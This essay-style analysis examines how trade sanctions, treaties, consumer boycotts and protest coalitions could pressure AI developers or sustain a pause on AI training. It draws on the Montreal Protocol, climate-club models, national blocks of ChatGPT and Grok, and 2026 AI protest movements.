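Governments brought nearly every country into the Montreal Protocol, even though each had reason to let others do the work. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators and clean electronics, damage the ozone layer wherever they escape. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs by 1998, and they later moved the deadline for a complete phase-out in rich countries up to the end of 1995. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the ozone layer that others protected, and could take over the industry they were closing down.

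The Protocol removed much of this advantage by restricting trade. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to refuse non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs, and threatened to refuse goods made using CFCs but not containing them. The treaty text, published by the UN's environment agency, UNEP, counts a country that rejects the controls on one chemical as a non-member for that chemical, so a government could not join and then ignore controls added later without facing trade restrictions. But a country that obeyed the rules without joining could escape the restrictions.

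South Korea is the clearest example of these rules influencing a country, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Its factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined the protocol in 1992. A year later, the protocol's members decided against restricting goods made with CFCs, because inspectors often could not detect their use. The threat seems to have influenced South Korea even though the members could hardly have carried it out.

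India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol unless they were given money. Together they had almost 40% of the world's people, and their use of refrigerators was about to grow quickly. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, but very few apart from Mexico joined until 1990, when members agreed to a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs. The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol.

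Each new member left non-members with fewer countries to trade with, which made staying out more expensive. The fund brought in two very large countries, and after that the trade restrictions gave almost everyone else a reason to follow. The OECD says nobody can separate the effects of the two measures. Brack, who studied the Protocol's trade rules, reports that even the negotiators disagreed about whether they had meant the restrictions to attract members or mainly to stop factories from moving abroad.

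Governments that pause AI training could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by denying chips to non-members and refusing to buy their AI services. They would find it harder to match the Protocol's luck in finding substitutes, because a government that gives up more capable AI has no obvious replacement for it. The American chemical company DuPont said in 1986 that substitutes for the main CFCs could be available within five years, and many industries replaced the chemicals more cheaply than they had predicted.

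### The price of staying out of a club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how large a trade penalty is needed to keep countries in a climate agreement. A self-interested country counts only its own share of the damage from its emissions. If ten equal countries behave this way, each sets its carbon price, the amount polluters pay per ton of carbon dioxide, at a tenth of the level that would be best for all of them together. Voluntary coalitions do little better. In Nordhaus's simplest model, they hold together only with two or three members, because each additional member raises what the agreement requires of each country, which makes leaving more tempting.

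His proposed club sets a minimum carbon price for members and charges a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In one example, the minimum is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow.

| Tariff on non-members | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year | −$8.2 billion a year |
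| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year | $44.1 billion a year |

Nordhaus then ran the model for 15 regions with different carbon prices and tariffs. No region joined when there was no tariff. At prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 3% was enough to capture all the gains from cooperation. At $50, a tariff of 5% captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. Most regions preferred paying a moderate tariff to making such expensive emissions cuts, and because few had joined, non-members paid the tariff on only a small part of their trade.

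The tariff is powerful partly because it benefits the countries that impose it, at least while it is small. Most sanctions hurt the people who impose them as well as the target. Customers who boycott a chatbot, for example, lose the use of it. But the model assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to forbid retaliation.

He leaves side payments out of the club because they can break it up. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and split it equally, 100 each, but any two can change the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. The Montreal fund largely avoided this problem by paying the agreed costs of compliance instead of dividing the whole gain.

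If the model applies to AI, a club could keep countries without leading developers in a pause much more easily than countries with them. Suppose a small country exports $50 billion worth of goods a year to members and could earn $1 billion a year by hosting a developer that wants to escape the pause. If its exporters bear the whole cost of a 3% tariff, they would lose $1.5 billion a year, so the country should turn the developer away. A country that exports $1 trillion a year to members, and whose own developers expect to earn $200 billion a year, would give in only to a tariff above 20%, and it would be large enough to retaliate.

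### Blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

Governments have already won quick changes by acting against AI products. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. The Philippines also briefly blocked it.

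| Government | Demand | Concession | Time until access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | Explain how ChatGPT uses personal data, let people object, and keep young children out | A clearer privacy notice, a form for refusing the use of one's data in training, and an age question | About four weeks |
| Indonesia, 2026 | Stop Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent | Limits on editing pictures of real people, and a written promise of further safeguards | About three weeks |
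| Malaysia, 2026 | The same | Limits on editing pictures of real people, and additional safeguards | Just under two weeks |

Musk's companies announced the main limits on Grok within days of the first block. By then regulators in Britain and California were also investigating, so the limits can't be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone.

These governments had a stake of their own because they were protecting their residents. A national block also largely works without help from abroad. If Malaysia blocks Grok, most Malaysians lose easy access to it whether or not Thailand does the same, so Malaysia has little reason to wait for its neighbours. A pause on training, by contrast, is a public good, so Malaysia could leave it to others and would gain nothing by acting alone.

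The demands were also easy to meet. OpenAI kept ChatGPT and went on training new models, and xAI kept Grok. Under the deterrence condition, the threat of losing even a modest market can get a developer to add a privacy form or an image filter, because it gains so little by refusing. A developer would be much less willing to give up its next model to get Italian or Indonesian customers back. Officials can also check a filter by typing a request into the chatbot, but they can't see a training run in another country.

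### A treaty that stops training

The most detailed plan for halting training comes from MIRI, the organisation behind the pledge to march on Washington. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023), a separate draft treaty, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

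The MIRI draft forbids training a model with more than 10^24 calculations, a little below what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Members track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and allow nobody to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

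These limits would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. The draft cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match what a run of 10^24 calculations achieves today with fewer than 10^22, and nobody would be monitoring a run that small. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research, though they dislike this step and expect it to be controversial.

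Under the plan, governments without leading developers matter mainly because a developer could work from their territory. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The draft would offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on those that still refused to join. If necessary, members would go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project.

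Such pressure would be credible coming from the world's two largest economies. But the draft acknowledges that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree, and it proposes starting with smaller confidence-building steps. Its solution for reluctant outsiders assumes that the two governments with the most to lose have already joined.

Middle powers, countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan with large economies but no developer in the lead, could try to start without the United States and China. They could form a club that denies chips, data centres and customers to any developer that trains above an agreed limit. As in the Montreal Protocol, each new member would increase the penalty for everyone outside. Membership would be hardest for the early members, who would be penalising the United States and China while the club was still small. Many of them also depend on the United States for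 their defence, so Washington could retaliate in ways that Nordhaus's model leaves out.

### A coalition of democracies

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested a different group, a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI rules, share advanced chips among its members and keep those chips from adversaries. Under the rules he proposed, independent assessors would test the most powerful models, and governments could block those the assessors judged too dangerous. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. He thinks that the coalition would struggle to inspect the places where the danger is greatest, and that countries will not readily obey rules they had no part in writing. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as possible recipients of benefits from the coalition.

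Ryan would begin with a UN process on verification and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central part in setting standards. He points out that the nuclear powers built an inspection system that included their rivals. But he also notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for biological weapons after a decade of negotiations.

His objection applies most strongly to a pause on training, because a coalition that excludes China cannot inspect Chinese data centres. It is weaker as an argument about which countries to start with. The Montreal Protocol started with the countries that made and used most CFCs, and added funding for the others three years later. A coalition could grow in the same way if any country could join by accepting the same limits. But Amodei's coalition is also meant to keep its members ahead of their adversaries,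 who would have little reason to accept limits that preserved that lead.

### Which governments have leverage

A few countries without leading developers control things that every leading developer needs. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with them. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with such leverage might join the United States and China on the council that runs their agreement.

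| What a government controls | Examples | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | Fewer new chips, but only after months or years |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Developers soon stop expanding, but keep the chips they have |
| Sites and power for data centres | United Arab Emirates | An immediate loss of computing power for any developer that depends on them |
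| A market | Italy, Indonesia | Lost revenue, which the developer may be able to replace |
| A vote at the UN | Most countries | No direct loss to the developer |

The United States has already persuaded two of these countries, the Netherlands and Japan, to join a sanction. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over some of the lost business, so the United States spent months negotiating with their governments, and both introduced controls in 2023. Both countries gave up sales in a dispute the United States began, though neither was trying to change how an AI developer behaved.

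The Netherlands would find it much harder to use this leverage against American developers. ASML's machines contain American parts, which is one reason Washington could pressure the Dutch. The Netherlands would also lose some of its most valuable exports. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and has even less freedom to refuse Washington. These countries could do a great deal to sustain a pause that the United States supported, but they are poorly placed to impose one that it opposed.

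Countries with only a market or a vote to offer have less to lose by joining. If enough large markets acted together, they could make a narrow demand expensive to refuse, as Indonesia and Malaysia did separately. Most governments could also use their UN votes to help set up a body that rules publicly on what counts as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers needed such a ruling before they could boycott together, and the Dutch government might find it easier to stop a shipment if the body had already ruled that the buyer was breaking the pause.

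## Keeping participants in over months

Customers, students and volunteers have to keep choosing to take part in a campaign. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription goes without the chatbot month after month, while her anger fades and the product improves. Her friends may admire her for cancelling, but few will notice six months later that she still hasn't resubscribed.

Suppose 100,000 customers stop paying a developer $20 a month, so it loses $2 million in the first month. If a tenth of the remaining participants start paying again each month, about 28,000 are left after a year, and the developer's total losses never exceed $20 million. It would lose less by waiting than by making a concession that costs $30 million. If only a twentieth start paying again each month, the total approaches $40 million and conceding is cheaper. Halving the dropout rate increases the developer's total losses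 as much as doubling the number of people who join.

### Punishing people who drop out

Participants could discourage dropping out by criticising or shunning those who do it, but this is unpleasant, and the whole campaign benefits no matter who does the criticising or shunning. Someone who keeps to the boycott but leaves others to confront the quitters is a second-order free rider. If everyone behaves this way, dropping out has no consequences.

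Robert Axelrod simulated the problem in 1986. Each of 20 players could cheat, which gained the cheat 3 points and took 1 from every other player. A player who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. Successful players passed on their habits to the next generation. After 100 generations, only one of five runs had produced even a partial norm against cheating. In two runs the players cheated freely and hardly ever punished. Players lost points by punishing, so those who left it to others did better.

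Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone who saw cheating and didn't punish it. All five runs now ended with frequent punishment and little cheating, though the players had to be fairly vengeful at the start. In 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model and found that the norm could collapse if they ran it for longer or changed the payoffs slightly.

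Toshio Yamagishi studied a different remedy, also in 1986, with Japanese students in groups of four. Each student decided how much money to give to the other three, and the experimenter doubled the gift. The students could also pay into a fund that fined whoever had given least. Groups gave much more when the fine was three times the fund. Students who distrusted other people gave little without a fund, but they were more willing than the others to pay for one.

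People have to pay into a punishment fund before anyone has cheated, but they pay to punish one another directly only after someone cheats. Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski let participants choose between the two systems in 2012, and most chose the fund when it also fined people who had refused to pay into it. Boyu Zhang and colleagues reported in 2014 that a fund became established only if it imposed such fines, though direct punishment lasted better than theory had predicted.

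Boycott organisers would struggle to copy either system. They can't see who has resubscribed, and a volunteer who resents their criticism can leave, whereas a medieval merchant needed his guild. Punishment is more practical between organisations. If a union or a university publicly joins a boycott and then drops out, its partners will notice, and it may need their help with something else.

### Supporters who gain nothing themselves

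In a 1977 paper, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald used the term "conscience constituents" for people who support a social movement organisation but would not benefit directly from its success. Such people often have money to spare, and their donations can pay staff who keep working when volunteers lose interest. But McCarthy and Zald thought these supporters fickle, because they care about many causes, and expected isolated supporters to give less steadily than members who know one another.

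Doug McAdam found evidence that personal ties matter in his study of the records of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign for which civil rights groups recruited mostly white northern students to register Black voters in Mississippi. About 720 of the accepted applicants went and about 240 withdrew. The two groups had expressed similar commitment to the cause on their application forms, but those who went belonged to more organisations and had closer ties to other volunteers.

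Organisers can use such ties by recruiting whole groups at once. Anthony Oberschall argued in 1973 that movements usually grow this way. During the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, Black churches raised money and helped run car pools for more than a year. The car pools made it easier to go without the buses, and a churchgoer who gave up might have had to explain herself to her congregation. However, the boycotters were themselves victims of segregation, so they had a stronger reason to persist than outsiders do.

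### A walkout with 22 partners

Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions launched the nonprofit Irreplaceable in August 2026. It tried to recruit existing groups to oppose AI, and organised a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". An early version of its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists 18 partners, and a later version lists 22, including National Nurses United, Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement.

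Activists rallied in 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, roughly one for each of the 22 partner organisations. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of people at one New York campus. The organisers had aimed for more than 100 colleges, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile account of the group. An organisation that lends its name has not necessarily asked its members to do anything.

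Demands varied by place. The national organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say, a share of the economic benefits and better protection. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a local organiser calls for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Students in Florida focused on surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Boston, the head of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech", Boston 25 News (2026) reports. Colorado's legislature could satisfy many of the Denver protesters by restricting data centres, but developers could then build them in another state.

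Some organisers see this variety as a strength. At a London march in February, Maxime Fournes, head of the campaign group PauseAI, told the crowd that when people with such different concerns all want AI to slow down, it may be time to listen. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators worried about their livelihoods marching beside people worried about extinction. Many of them mentioned data centres and water. Attendance peaked at around 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

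Turnout at other protests doesn't show that a broader demand brings out more people. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026) puts the July march for a conditional pause at about 400 people. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gives a lower figure. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»: Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο* covers a November rally by the same organisers, and WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) covers a protest at one Connecticut arts school.

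| Protest in 2026 | Demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 11 July | Each major developer should promise to pause if the others do | Over 200, or about 400 |
| OpenAI's San Francisco office, 20 October | Freeze AI until the public has a say | About two dozen |
| San Francisco, 14 November | A treaty between the United States and China that bans superintelligence | About 150 |
| New Haven arts school, November | Keep AI out of an arts education | Nearly 200 |

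The July and November marches in San Francisco were on Saturdays, while the walkout was on a Tuesday and had dozens of other sites, so the demand may not explain the difference. The New Haven students, who outnumbered the protesters at OpenAI's office by about eight to one, had a direct grievance because the school had made an AI-generated poster of one of them. They could also leave class with their friends.

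Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to Central Park in June 1982. That movement was also broad, but it made the precise demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. "Freeze AI" doesn't specify which systems developers must stop building or who would check that they had stopped. A coalition with many grievances can keep its demand clear if every group states it in the same words.

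*Our Plan*, from the walkout's organisers, Irreplaceable, sets out a timetable of building support in 2026, a wider coalition in 2027, pressure on candidates in 2028 and binding federal rules by January 2030. This is easier for each participant than a boycott, since she can attend a meeting or vote without giving anything up every month. In Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, advises ordinary users to keep using chatbots and says that only political action will slow the companies. But he fears that very dangerous systems will exist by the end of 2027, two years before Irreplaceable hopes to have its rules.

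### When a public gesture replaces real help

Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested in a series of experiments, published in 2014, whether a token gesture such as signing a petition makes people more or less willing to give real help later. In one, they gave some people at a Canadian university a poppy to wear in honour of veterans, others a poppy in an envelope, and a third group nothing. Someone further along then asked them all for a donation. People given a poppy in an envelope donated more than those wearing one, and those wearing one did not donate reliably more than people given nothing.

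Kristofferson and colleagues concluded that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, while a private one makes them think about whether they share the cause's values. The difference disappeared when the researchers prompted public supporters to think about those values too. People who made a public gesture were no less generous than those who had done nothing, so a campaign may lose little by asking for one. It could gain more by asking people to sign privately first, then asking them for something more demanding. A customer who announces a real cancellation differs because she has already given something up.

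### PauseAI's attempt to build a lasting movement

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 as a network of local groups. It wants a binding treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes describe its strategy in a fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argue that politicians who privately accept the danger will not act until voters push them to. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support.

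Da Rui and Fournes expect a shocking event to bring in far more people than the movement normally has, but only briefly. An organisation that already exists could direct those people towards a particular law or treaty before they lose interest. This is why PauseAI puts effort into local groups between protests. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that a movement cannot rally behind a long list of carefully qualified policies, so PauseAI campaigns for a single demand.

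PauseAI had operated in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 in three years. That is at most about $200,000 a year, or $13,000 per country. Irreplaceable was offering campaign organisers $2,000 a week, according to Protos, so two of them would cost more in a year than all of PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes had enough money to last until October 2026. Their larger protests suggest growth, but don't show that earlier protesters came back.

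A movement may have to lose some of its most committed members to keep the rest. PauseAI refused to organise illegal protests, and says two people who wanted them left to found Stop AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after alleged threats by a man linked to Stop AI, and that Stop AI denounced him. Nurses' unions and parents' groups would probably leave a coalition that tolerated such threats.

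### What opponents of genetically modified food had

In Europe, a small movement against genetically modified (GM) food won lasting restrictions. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The disease damaged trust in officials who called food safe, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. GM crops began to arrive from America the same year. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, several governments banned approved crops, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more. Approvals did not resume until 2004.

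This history supports PauseAI's view that campaigners should be ready before a crisis. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an analysis by the research group Social Change Lab published in Waging Nonviolence, similarly argues that trigger events amplify movements that already exist. The European campaign also did not need a large crowd to keep turning out, because the restrictions stayed in place once supermarkets had changed suppliers and governments had stopped approving crops. A campaign against a developer could aim for similarly lasting restrictions by getting a few large buyers to write conditions into their contracts.

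European shoppers had a personal stake in GM food because they expected to eat it. They gave up little by avoiding GM ingredients, whereas many people would miss a chatbot. Most AI products also reach customers without going through a shop that could refuse to stock them. The biggest difference is that Europe could keep GM crops out of its own fields while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of them. If Europe stopped training advanced AI and American developers did not, Europeans would still face most of the danger.

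### How a target can break a coalition

A developer doesn't need to satisfy everyone who opposes it. It only needs enough of them to leave.

| Move by the target | Why participants leave | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant part of the demand | Moderate supporters think they have won | State in advance how much is enough |
| Satisfy one group | That group has no further grievance | Agree that no group will settle alone |
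| Punish a few people | Others fear that they will be next | Hide names and pay for legal help |
| Wait | Costs mount and attention fades | Set dates for renewed action and lower the cost of staying |

Suppose a boycott needs 100,000 people and has 120,000, of whom 50,000 object to a military contract, 40,000 to job losses and 30,000 to a missing safety report. If the developer publishes the report, those 30,000 leave the boycott, and the remaining 90,000 are too few. The groups could promise in advance to stay until the developer meets every demand. But once the report was published, the 30,000 would be in the same position as outsiders, making sacrifices over other people's grievances.

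Concessions may have weakened the nuclear freeze movement. The political scientist David Meyer argued that it lost force as politicians adopted weaker versions of its demand and the Reagan administration softened its language and pursued arms talks. On a much smaller scale, the New Haven school held an assembly about AI on the day of the walkout. One of the student organisers told WSHU that staff had rushed through AI's drawbacks and that the speaker's job was to promote AI. The principal said she supported the students' right to express themselves, but marked those who walked out as absent.

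Opponents can also make a movement embarrassing to belong to. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link fake accounts that mocked AI's critics with offensive memes to a political fund with ties to OpenAI. Johnston himself runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law.

Waiting is often the easiest response for a protest's target, and some protesters try to make waiting damaging. In November 2026 Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office over AI systems that improve themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days. Pressure on a target usually fades with time, but in a hunger strike it grows as the striker's health declines. However,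 very few people will go on hunger strike, and a company that doubts the striker's resolve may still wait.

### Saying when the sanction will end

A target has a reason to concede only if conceding will end the sanction. Suppose a boycott will cost a developer another $20 million, and meeting the demand would cost $12 million. The developer should concede if it expects that to prevent more than 60% of the remaining loss. If it expects the boycotters to continue anyway or make a new demand, it does better by refusing.

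The sanctions on Iraq had this problem. In 1991 the UN Security Council said it would lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. But American officials made clear that they wanted sanctions to continue while Saddam Hussein remained in power, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that disarmament should be enough. Hussein could therefore expect little reward for cooperating with weapons inspectors. By contrast, the researchers who boycotted KAIST asked for one promise and ended their boycott when they received it.

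A stated condition for ending the boycott also helps participants stay together. Without one, a customer who returns because she thinks the boycott has succeeded looks the same as one who has given up, and others may follow either. The condition should be as easy to check as the trigger that started the boycott, and organisers should say who will decide whether the developer has met it. If the condition is a promise about future conduct, organisers also need a way to restart the boycott, because the developer may break the promise once customers return.
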